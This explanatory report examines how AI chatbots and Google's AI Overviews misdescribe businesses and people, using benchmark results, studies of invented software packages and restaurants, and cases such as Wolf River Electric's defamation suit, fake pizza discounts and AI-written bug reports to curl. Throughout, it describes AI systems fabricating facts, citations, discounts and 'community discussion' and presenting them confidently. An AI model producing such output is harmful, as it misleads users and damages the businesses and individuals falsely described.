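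Many systems also cut pages into short passages, which can separate a fact from the name it belongs to. Suppose a local newspaper article reports that Tern Street Bakery passed its inspection, then discusses a rival, Hollis Bread, and adds a few sentences later that "the bakery also paid $5,000 for leaving nuts off its labels". If the software cuts the text just after Hollis Bread's name, the passage about the fine no longer names the bakery that paid it. A model answering a question about Tern Street could easily attribute the fine to Tern Street, because the passage comes from an article that mentions it.

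When two businesses have the same name, it may be unclear which one a page is about, even if the page is complete. The chatbot is then more likely to describe the business with more coverage. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions that each had two right answers, such as the birth years of Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the professor. They started with one document supporting each answer. When they increased this to three documents for one of the answers, the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to leave out the other answer. If the Tern Street Bakery that went bankrupt was in a large city with several newspapers, a chatbot may similarly overlook the solvent bakery with the same name.

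The only figure for how often this happens to companies comes from LLM Listed, a firm that sells a brand protection service. It published the figure in the same press release it used to launch that service, *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026).

### Writing one answer from pages that disagree

The passages that reach the model often contradict each other. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a program that detected more than one such contradiction for about 68% of a set of ambiguous questions. The model has to work out whether two pages disagree because one is wrong, because one is old or because they are about different businesses. Each case calls for a different answer. The model should ignore a false page, but if the pages describe two different bakeries, the user needs to hear about both.

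Wang and colleagues gave models questions with two right answers, then added up to three documents supporting a false one. Accuracy fell by 46%. On a separate test that used subtly falsified documents, GPT-4o-mini got 31% of the questions right from memory but only 21% after reading the documents. The other two models did no worse with the documents than without them. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher.

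A model may also add details that make an answer more convincing. In Luo and Chen's experiment, answers that recommended the fake brand referred to its popularity with other people 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that didn't. Some described "community discussion" that appeared on none of the altered pages. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made this worse, and raised the share of fake recommendations by 18 percentage points for one small model and 9 for another. A chatbot could turn one angry review of a bakery into "customers often complain". The second Munich Overview, which had merged two businesses, also stated that "many" of those affected reported unclear bills.

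A chatbot can also merge two businesses as a by-product of writing smoothly. Suppose it has to combine a passage about a publisher's subscriptions and another about a similarly named firm's invoices into one paragraph that answers the user's question. Joining the two names with "also known as" makes the paragraph read smoothly, but it also attributes every complaint about the second firm to the publisher.

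### Citations that support something else

Some systems have the model write citations while it writes its answer. Others compare each finished sentence with the retrieved pages and link it to the closest match. Both methods can choose a page that resembles a sentence without supporting it. For example, a claim that Verlagshaus24 bills people for "Premium Gold" packages could be linked to an article about another company that does so, because only the name is different.

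A link doesn't guarantee that the chatbot used the page. Guerra and colleagues distinguish pages whose content appears in an answer from pages that the answer only lists. Five links under a claim about the bakery look like five sources for it, but there may be only one, or none. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that Overviews contain claims that their cited sources don't support.

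The Munich Overviews attached link symbols to whole passages instead of single claims, and the first sentence of the earlier one contained at least five allegations. Google argued in court that users know they should check the links, but the judges thought readers would normally see no reason to. A reader who did click would have found a real law firm warning about plausible complaints. They would have discovered the mistake only by reading the article and noticing that it never mentioned the publishers.

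## How often do chatbots get companies, products and people wrong?

How often chatbots are wrong depends on the model, the question and whether the chatbot searches the web. The most useful recent tests measure how often models guess when they don't know a fact, how often Google's AI Overviews answer short factual questions correctly, and how often models invent software or restaurants. These tests mostly count false descriptions, and none gives a rate for false accusations.

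### How AA-Omniscience measures guessing

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system that used GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The remaining questions need a short, exact answer that few people outside the field would know, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

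The models have no web search or other tools. They are instructed to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is too vague, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

The hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

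The rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model with a rate of 50% gave a wrong answer to half of these questions and abstained or was too vague on the rest.

Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that abstained on every question would score zero. In November 2025 that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three gave more right answers than wrong ones.

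In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' description of its methods. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* notes that most models score lower on it because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions should not be compared.

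### Why a 50% rate doesn't mean that half the answers are false

The leading models differ widely in how much they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, but each developer defines its own settings, so "high" at one company may not match "high" at another.

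People can easily misread these rates as the share of all answers that are false. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%. It answered 40 questions without getting them right, and half of those replies, or 20, were false. So 20% of all its answers were false, not 50%. In general,

false share of all answers = (1 − share correct) × hallucination rate

A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer false statements. If it gets 95 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other five, its hallucination rate is 100%, but only 5% of its answers are false.

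Applying the formula to the autumn 2026 results gives:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct | False share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | probably at least 68% | probably at most 19% |

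The figure of 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are rougher. Artificial Analysis ranks it second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it presumably did at least as well as the older Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% right.

These numbers are much better than those of a year earlier, even though the new questions are harder. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of all its answers were false. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. But progress has been uneven. On version 1.1, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra's 50%.

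Argon, the more cautious of Google's two models, made false statements in reply to only about 2% of the questions, but it left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon answered ten more correctly than Argon and two or three more incorrectly. Many users would accept the extra false answers in exchange for the extra correct ones, but a business that is the subject of one of those false answers benefits only if some of the extra correct answers are about it too. In late October, Google had released both models only to selected users, so most people weren't yet getting such cautious answers.

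### What these rates can tell a business

AA-Omniscience doesn't measure how often models get businesses wrong. Business is only one of its six subject areas. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score overall, but GPT-5.1 was the most reliable on business questions. The questions also come from authoritative publications, which seldom mention small local businesses.

Error rates in everyday use could be lower or higher than in the test. The test questions are deliberately hard, and a chatbot with web search could look up many of the answers, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. But few users tell a chatbot that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and without that instruction a model may guess more. Each test question also calls for just one fact, while someone who asks about a contractor usually gets several paragraphs, any of which could contain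 an error.

The results are more useful for comparing models. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score in October while guessing far less than its main rivals, so a leading model doesn't have to guess on half of what it doesn't know. If Tern Street Bakery is too obscure for a model to have learned anything about it, the model's hallucination rate matters more to the bakery than its accuracy, because the hallucination rate suggests how likely the model is to make something up.

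### AI Overviews on 4,326 searches

AA-Omniscience excludes web search, but Google's AI Overviews depend on it. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test the Overviews. The Miami Herald's reprint of the article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports the results. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of difficult factual questions with short answers. The Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after it had switched to Gemini 3.

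Some errors were about third parties. The Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it cited, one didn't mention the opening date, one was inexact and one gave both years. In another case, the Overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

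False denials like the one about Yo-Yo Ma could do more damage than getting a museum's date wrong by a year. Suppose a homeowner asks whether Quillfeather Plumbing has a licence, and the Overview links to the official register but wrongly states that the register has no record of one. The homeowner will probably conclude that the firm is operating illegally.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models' scores on a smaller version, which Google has fact-checked, are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. That mostly answers the complaint about mistakes. The complaint about realism is stronger, because people often search for things that are much easier to find than the answers to SimpleQA's questions. They also search for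 things with no short, settled answer, such as whether a contractor is any good.

For the same reason, the most alarming number in the Times article is unreliable. The Times multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that the Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. A 9% error rate would produce about 51 million an hour only if every search displayed an Overview and was as hard as a SimpleQA question. Even if only one search in ten had an Overview and 1% of those were wrong, Google would still show more than half a million wrong answers an hour.

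### Correct answers with missing support

Oumi also checked whether the pages cited by an Overview supported it. The Times reported that 37% of the correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February.

Webb, writing for Oumi, describes these two figures differently. They come from the 158 searches for which Oumi could compare the old and new Overviews, and they are shares of all the Overviews, including the incorrect ones. Among the correct Overviews, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to 60%. With so few searches, each figure could easily be seven or eight points too high or too low. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

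For the February Overviews alone, Webb gives results for 1,609 searches:

| Result | Searches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

These Overviews contained 4,876 separate claims, about three each, and the cited pages supported 67% of them. An Overview went in the second row if it had even one unsupported claim, so the unsupported third of the claims affected more than half of the correct answers.

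An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Oumi could see only the passages that Google linked to, and Google's system may have used other parts of those pages or sources it didn't list. Oumi used its own software to judge whether a passage supported a claim, and it promotes that software in the same post. Its staff checked some judgments by hand and found few errors, but one of the samples Webb describes had only 25 Overviews.

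The accuracy figure, by contrast, can understate errors, because Oumi counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, whatever else it contained. For example, an Overview that gave the right opening year for Tern Street Bakery but falsely added that the bakery belonged to a chain that went bankrupt would count as correct. So 91% is an upper limit on the share of these Overviews that contained no false statement, and the true share could be much lower.

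Google says that Overviews are more accurate than its model is without search, and its own tests support this. According to the Miami Herald reprint, Google found that Gemini 3 by itself gave incorrect information 28% of the time. An Overview can also change between searches made seconds apart.

### Products that don't exist

Invented products are easy to count in software, because public registries list the packages programmers can install. If a package isn't in the registry, instructions to install it from there are false. Dasu and colleagues gave impossible programming requests to 17 open models. Overall, the models hallucinated in 54% of their replies and correctly refused in 31%. The best model hallucinated 23% of the time and the worst 90%.

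Even the largest models hallucinated at a rate of 61% when asked about plausible packages and features that don't exist, and the rate was higher for some kinds of package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. When the researchers asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package nobody has published, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 hallucinated on the same request.

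Two-thirds of all the hallucinations came with no warning that anything might be wrong. The researchers also gave the models 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, and only one of the 1,547 replies was an unjustified refusal, so the models clearly had room to be more careful.

Some of the requests were about real software. One was for code that uses "rsa_fastfactor.h", a nonexistent component of OpenSSL, which is a widely used encryption library. A chatbot that explains how to use it describes a real product falsely, and OpenSSL's maintainers may have to deal with the confused users. When a model invents a package, an attacker can also publish malicious code under the made-up name.

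The researchers wrote these requests to catch models out, so 61% does not measure how often everyday programming answers contain an invented product. A programmer who asks about a real package will usually get better results. The study also left out the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The grader was a language model, although it agreed with human graders on 130 of 138 replies.

The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in whether a reply was a hallucination, while the choice of model explained only 15%. Any test of this kind could therefore make the same models look much better or worse by using different requests.

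### Restaurants that nobody can find

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, ran a test much closer to the bakery's situation. They asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They varied the imaginary user's age, income, sex and home area, and sent nearly a million queries. Then they looked for each recommended restaurant in a database of real ones.

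On average, 31% of the recommendations matched no real restaurant in the area. The newer models did better, but not by much:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% (GPT-4o-mini) | 24% (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Google | 32% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 24% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Some of the unmatched restaurants may be real. A database can miss a place that has just opened, and a model may recommend one that has closed or is in the next neighbourhood. A closed restaurant would still waste the user's trip, but the model would not have invented it.

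The models made more of these errors in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews, as one would expect if they have less information about places that people rarely write about. Errors were also more common in richer neighbourhoods after adjusting for other differences. The researchers suggest that these areas may have more small, exclusive restaurants with little presence online.

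When the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna access to web search, the share of unmatched restaurants fell clearly in only two of the five cities. The model did badly in mostly the same neighbourhoods with and without search. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and told them to choose ten, and the share of unmatched restaurants dropped to almost zero.

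An invented restaurant takes a place in the answer that a real one could have had. In the original experiment, the models never mentioned 94% of the restaurants in an average neighbourhood. Even when given the list of 100, they never chose about 42% of those listed. Leaving a business out isn't a false claim about it, and no short list can include everyone, but an owner who checks only for false statements won't notice the omission.

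Chen and colleagues checked whether restaurants existed, but not whether the models described them correctly. If a chatbot recommended Tern Street Bakery but gave the wrong opening hours, the recommendation would still count as a success.

Chatbots have misstated restaurants' opening hours even when they had the correct data. *LEMON* (2026) describes two older models that were given a record listing The Lark, a restaurant in Santa Barbara, as closed on Mondays. Both wrote that it was open every day, and one gave its closing time as 10 p.m. while the other gave midnight. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) reports that the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet described a restaurant called La Mimosa as closed on Thursdays, although it had just retrieved data listing the restaurant as open that day.

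These are individual examples, so they don't establish how often models get opening hours wrong, but they do show that models can make mistakes even when given accurate data. Summarising a week of varying hours gives models more opportunities for error than copying names from a list, which was all they had to do in the restaurant experiment.

### Why these figures can't give a rate for false accusations

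None of these studies gives a representative rate of false accusations against businesses. AA-Omniscience doesn't separate accusations from other errors, and Oumi didn't report how many of the false answers alleged wrongdoing. The software and restaurant studies counted software and restaurants that don't exist, rather than false accusations against real businesses.

Assuming that accusations make up a fixed share of errors doesn't give a usable estimate of their rate either, because that share depends heavily on how many people ask loaded questions.

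Lawsuits don't help much in estimating the error rate either. The cases brought by Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers concern accusations that the businesses happened to discover. Nobody knows how many other businesses chatbots have accused without the businesses finding out, or how many accurate answers chatbots gave about businesses in the same period.

False accusations could also be too rare for a test of ordinary size to measure. Suppose one in 2,000 answers about businesses contains a false accusation. A test with 4,326 questions, the number Oumi used, would find about two on average and have roughly a one in nine chance of finding none. But a million such answers would contain about 500.

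## What do the errors cost the people and businesses described?

Nobody has added up the losses that chatbots' errors cause third parties, and the evidence consists of individual cases. Public records document a few of the losses, such as the time programmers spend on false bug reports. Others are known only from the affected business's own account. The largest sums are alleged in a lawsuit, and no court has tested those allegations.

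### The contracts that Wolf River Electric lost

The most detailed account of lost business comes from Wolf River Electric's case against Google. Four friends founded the company in 2014, and The Star describes it as Minnesota's largest solar contractor. The company gives its version of events in its *Summons* (2025), which includes the complaint it served on Google that March. Google denied the allegations in April.

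According to the complaint, Wolf River employees found around 2 September 2024 that Google was showing a false claim about a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. One AI Overview cited "recent news reports" and described allegations that the company misled customers about savings, pressured them to sign and hid fees. Other searches produced different versions, with one dating the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. One listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although it doesn't lend money, and mentioned court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers.

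The attorney general really had sued solar companies, but not this one. The Overview that cited "recent news reports" listed four sources, and Wolf River Electric alleges that none of them supported the claim:

| Cited page | What the complaint says about it |
|---|---|
| Attorney general's announcement, April 2022 | Lists ten parties and never mentions Wolf River |
| Radio station's report on the same lawsuit | Never mentions Wolf River |
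| *Star Tribune* article on hidden fees in solar sales | Reports no lawsuit against Wolf River |
| Customer review on Angie's List | Contains nothing about the attorney general |

The newspaper article may explain the confusion. It covered the attorney general's case against four solar lenders and also mentioned a man who had contacted Wolf River because of its radio advertising.

Customers could find the claim without already suspecting anything, because Google suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" when they typed the company's name. These suggestions partly reflect other people's searches, so worried customers may have made them more prominent and led more customers to the Overview. Readers saw a note that the AI was experimental only if they clicked "Show more".

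The complaint lists the business that the company lost between 3 and 11 March 2025, just before it sued:

| Date | Lost business | Price | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Contract for 32 solar panels | $39,680 | Lawsuits that came up on Google |
| 4 March | Proposal, not yet signed | $26,400 | Online research showing a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| 5 March | Contract for 104 solar panels | $150,000 | Google's claims about a lawsuit |
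| 11 March | Non-profit's solar project | $147,400 | "Several lawsuits in the last year" |
| 11 March | Same non-profit's lighting project | $26,644 | The same |

The cancelled work comes to about $364,000, or $390,000 with the unsigned proposal. The Star gives a figure of $388,000 for terminated contracts.

The link to Google is clearer for some of these losses than for others. The customer with the $150,000 contract specifically complained about Google's claims, and cancelled even after the chief executive explained that they were false. The non-profit doesn't say, in the words quoted, where it had read about the lawsuits.

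The figures are also the prices of the jobs, so they overstate the profit the company lost. A contractor that loses a $150,000 job saves the cost of 104 panels and the labour to install them. If the company's profit margin were 20%, the $364,000 of cancelled work would have earned it about $73,000.

### From $364,000 to $210 million

Wolf River claims far more in damages than its complaint itemises. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter sent with the complaint that put the company's 2024 damages at $24.7 million. In a court-required disclosure in June 2025, the company estimated damages of about $110 million to $210 million. Four of its executives had joined the case by then, so the higher range covers five plaintiffs.

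The Star reports that the $24.7 million is for lost sales. The passages of the federal ruling reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy don't break down either total. The judge didn't need a breakdown, because he only had to decide when Google learned that the case was worth more than $75,000. Part of the higher range may be for damage to reputation, since the letter also claimed general damages "without requiring proof of specific financial harm".

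A loss of $24.7 million would equal about 620 contracts of $39,680 each. The complaint names no customer who left in 2024, though its list isn't meant to be complete. A loss that large is possible for the largest contractor in the state, especially if many people read the claim and never got in touch. But to blame Google for all of it, the company would have to rule out other causes, such as expensive loans, competition and the bad reviews that did appear on some sites.

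Even so, several legal experts think the case is unusually strong. The Volokh Conspiracy cites evidence of specific losses and the company's apparent status as a private figure, which lowers the degree of fault it has to prove.

### How the claim spread

Other people soon repeated the claim. On 27 February 2025 a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing Wolf River over hidden fees. Someone who had just interviewed with the company replied that there were "major red flags", so the claim may have driven away job applicants as well. By 12 March, Google's ordinary results for "wolf river electric lawsuit" included the Reddit thread. A reader who distrusted the Overview could have scrolled down and found what looked like independent confirmation.

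Wolf River Electric's chief executive told the New York Times that competitors were bringing up the false claim about a lawsuit in sales meetings. Some AI Overviews also explained how to complain to the attorney general. The company alleges that several customers did, which would mean it had to deal with the regulator as well.

Three founders and the chief financial officer joined the case in May 2025, alleging that Overviews had accused them personally. One Overview described a settlement between the attorney general and the company and its president, with a suspended penalty of $100,000. But several of the searches the plaintiffs submitted as evidence contained the words "mn attorney general" along with an executive's name. Few homeowners would type that, so these examples are weak evidence of lost customers, even though the answers were false.

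### Two courts and no verdict

Wolf River and Google spent most of the case's first year disputing which court should hear it. Wolf River, which sued in Minnesota state court, served the complaint on 14 March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June. Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. He held that the 30 days began on 14 March because Google received a letter demanding $24.7 million that day.

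That ruling was about timing and didn't address whether Google had defamed anyone. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes, had found no report of a state-court decision on the merits by 15 November 2026, so the losses remain allegations.

Google's spokesman said the company had "acted quickly to fix" the error, but The Star reports that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced it in November 2025. Wolf River Electric's chief executive said he feared his company could go out of business if the answers didn't change.

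Individuals can lose work too. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a concert cancelled because of a false AI Overview. The harm isn't always financial. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning found his photograph on an article about a sexual misconduct trial that had nothing to do with him. An Indian news site had produced the article with a chatbot, and Microsoft's MSN portal had carried it. Fanning called the experience traumatising.

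### A feature built to match a hallucination

False descriptions can cause problems even when they are flattering. Soundslice, a website for learning and practising music, has a tool that turns photographs of sheet music into interactive scores. In July 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty wrote on his blog that people had begun uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations instead. These contained guitar tablature typed in ordinary keyboard characters, which Soundslice couldn't read.

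Holovaty tried ChatGPT himself and found the reason. It was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import this kind of tablature to hear it played. New users arrived with a false idea of what the product did, and the company looked bad when the import failed. The company considered posting a notice to correct them, but decided to build the feature instead.

This is Holovaty's own account, though anyone can check that the feature now exists. He was glad to help users but uneasy about building a feature in response to misinformation. The company may have gained overall, because ChatGPT was sending it new users for free and it could meet their expectations with a modest amount of programming. If a chatbot wrongly said that a plumber offered 24-hour emergency service, the plumber would have to hire someone for the night shift to meet customers' expectations.

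### Invented discounts and impostors' phone numbers

Restaurants also have to decide whether to honour offers that chatbots invent. In August 2025 Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, asked its Facebook followers not to use Google's AI to look up its specials. It wrote that the AI was describing offers that didn't exist, that customers were yelling at its employees, and that it would not honour the offers. A member of the family that owns the pizzeria told a local television station that customers had expected a large pizza for the price of a small one.

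If a small pizza costs $14 and a large one $22, the restaurant loses $8 each time it honours the invented offer of a large for the price of a small. If it refuses, it may lose a regular customer. The pizzeria published no count of the disputes, so there is no way to estimate its total loss, but the problem was common enough for the owners to post a public warning.

A wrong phone number can cost the customer more than the business. In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a property business in Las Vegas, searched for the customer-service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean and called the one in Google's AI Overview. The person who answered sounded knowledgeable and took his credit card details. Rivlin later noticed suspicious charges and realised he had spoken to an impostor. The Washington Post reported his account that August.

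Fraudsters were posting fake customer-service numbers online long before chatbots. An AI Overview makes the trick more effective by taking the number from a dubious page, where the other content might have made the reader suspicious, and displaying it as the answer. The business loses the call and may get an angry customer later, but it may never learn how many callers reached the wrong person. Rivlin's case is one person's experience, so it can't show how common the problem is.

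### Looking for records that never existed

Archives and libraries lose staff time to chatbot hallucinations. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives document more than a century of wars, warned researchers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot could produce references to documents that don't exist. It explained that these systems may make up a plausible catalogue number when they find nothing. It did not publish a count of requests for these nonexistent documents.

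Sarah Falls, who leads the Library of Virginia's work with researchers, told Scientific American that an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email seem to come from ChatGPT. Only some of those questions cite invented sources.

Requests for documents that a chatbot invented take archivists longer to answer than requests for real ones. An archivist can confirm that a letter exists by finding it, but to be confident that it doesn't exist, she may have to search several catalogues and boxes that nobody has fully catalogued. Some researchers also suspect the archive of hiding something, because the chatbot's reference looked so precise.

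### Security reports about bugs that aren't there

The best-documented case of chatbot errors taking up staff time involves curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers ask people to report security flaws privately, and until January 2026 they paid rewards for genuine ones. Some people asked a chatbot to find a flaw and submitted whatever it wrote. The reports used convincing technical language to describe attacks, sometimes on functions that curl doesn't contain.

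In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote that the project was receiving about two security reports a week and that about 20% of them were what he called AI slop. Only about 5% of the year's reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, usually for half an hour but sometimes for up to three hours.

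At that rate, the project would get about 21 worthless AI reports a year. They would take at least 30 hours of the team's time, or about 250 hours if every one were a difficult case. Most of the team are volunteers with only a few hours a week for curl, so even 30 hours matters. The team also has to put any convincing report ahead of other work, because it might be real.

Stenberg stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send in junk. The programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, so closing it also did harm if it discouraged any honest researchers. The evidence is better here than in the other cases because the project has published many of the bad reports for anyone to read and judge.

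AI has also helped curl. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible bugs found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. Stenberg praised the work. Rogers had used specialised tools and his own judgement, while the people who sent slop had often not checked whether the code they described existed.

### Paying to watch the answers

A business that wants to know how chatbots describe it can ask them itself or pay someone else to do so. Several companies sell software that sends a list of questions to chatbots every day and records the answers. In 2025 Otterly's cheapest plan had a list price of $29 a month, and Semrush's AI toolkit had a list price of $99 a month. Large companies pay much more for custom services. There is no reliable figure for what businesses spend in total.

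Tern Street Bakery was losing $1,500 a year to a false claim about a fine. The $99-a-month plan would cost it $1,188 a year, most of what it could hope to save, and the software would only alert the bakery to the claim, not remove it.

The bakery's owner could easily miss an occasional error when checking by hand. If 2% of answers mention the fine, she has only a 33% chance of seeing it if she asks 20 times. To have a 95% chance, she would need to ask about 150 times. At two minutes each, it would take her five hours to check one question on one chatbot.

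報新聞 recommends regular checks anyway, and advises anyone who finds an error to save a screenshot with the date, the name of the AI service and the question. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the article comes from a company that discloses that it sells its own AI reputation service.

The same conflict of interest affects most published figures on this subject, including LLM Listed's figure of one company in 20. A company that sells monitoring has a reason to report that errors are common, and it chooses which questions to ask and what counts as an error. A buyer should at least ask for the list of questions, the dates and a sample of the answers.

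Many vendors also offer to influence the answers, for example by rewriting a client's website or getting other sites to mention the client. They usually measure success by how often chatbots name the client. That number can rise while the descriptions stay wrong, so more mentions of a pizzeria may also lead more people to ask for the invented discount.

### Why small firms have more to lose

Small firms are more exposed to errors because less has been written about them, and readers are also less likely to recognize a false claim about one. If a chatbot stated that a supermarket chain had closed, most people would know better, and dozens of pages would contradict it. A newcomer to town who reads that Tern Street Bakery has closed has no reason to doubt it. Responding doesn't cost a small firm any less, either. Wolf River's own general counsel signed the complaint, but a bakery with four employees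 would have to hire a lawyer by the hour.

People ask about large companies far more often, so the total number of false answers about them may be higher. False answers may hardly affect a village bakery that relies on regular customers, who know its opening hours without asking a chatbot. The firms most at risk are probably those that depend on strangers making a large purchase once, such as roofers, movers and solar contractors, because their customers have good reason to look them up first.

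### Customers who never call

When a false claim drives people away before they call, the loss is hard to see even in good records.

A small business may be unable to tell from its call numbers whether a false claim has lost it customers. Suppose Quillfeather Plumbing normally gets 40 calls a month from new customers, and a false claim puts off one in ten. Over a year it gets 432 calls instead of 480. But if people call independently of one another, chance alone typically makes two such years differ by about 30 calls. The drop of 48 is only 1.6 times that, so chance could explain it, as could a mild winter or a new competitor. A company with a thousand times as many calls would lose 48,000, while chance would typically account for only about 1,000. That company could rule out chance, but it would still have to prove what caused the drop.

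*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says that harm to reputation is difficult to quantify and that most US plaintiffs in AI cases will likely be limited to the actual losses they can prove. A plumber who can't name one lost customer may therefore recover little, even if the chatbot's statement was plainly false and cost him thousands.

Some people give up before going to court. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. His lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the claim. 報新聞 reports that he had dropped the matter by February 2024, mainly because of the cost of suing.

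## When is a chatbot's maker liable under US law?

In the United States, a person or business seeking compensation for a chatbot's false accusation would normally sue for defamation, which is a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The law professor Eugene Volokh counts nine US defamation cases over AI output, including the two he describes in Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*. No US plaintiff had won damages by late 2025, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

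Defamation rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact, that it was about the plaintiff, that it was published, that the defendant was at fault and that the statement caused damage. Publishing a statement only means communicating it to someone other than the plaintiff, so one such reader is enough. A developer can win by defeating any one of the five points.

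### Would a reader take the answer as fact?

OpenAI has won one of these cases, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and couldn't read it, but after he tried several more times it produced a summary. The lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement, but ChatGPT wrote that it accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement and that the treasurer was Mark Walters, a radio host.

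The ABA Journal reports that Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and that he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI. In January 2024, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, so both sides gathered evidence. On 19 May 2025, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

One ground was that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate a fact. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had argued for a very broad version of this, suggesting that ChatGPT's output is "probabilistic" and so can never really be a factual assertion. If that were right, no chatbot could defame anyone. The argument also doesn't account for what users see, which is an ordinary sentence without any probabilities attached.

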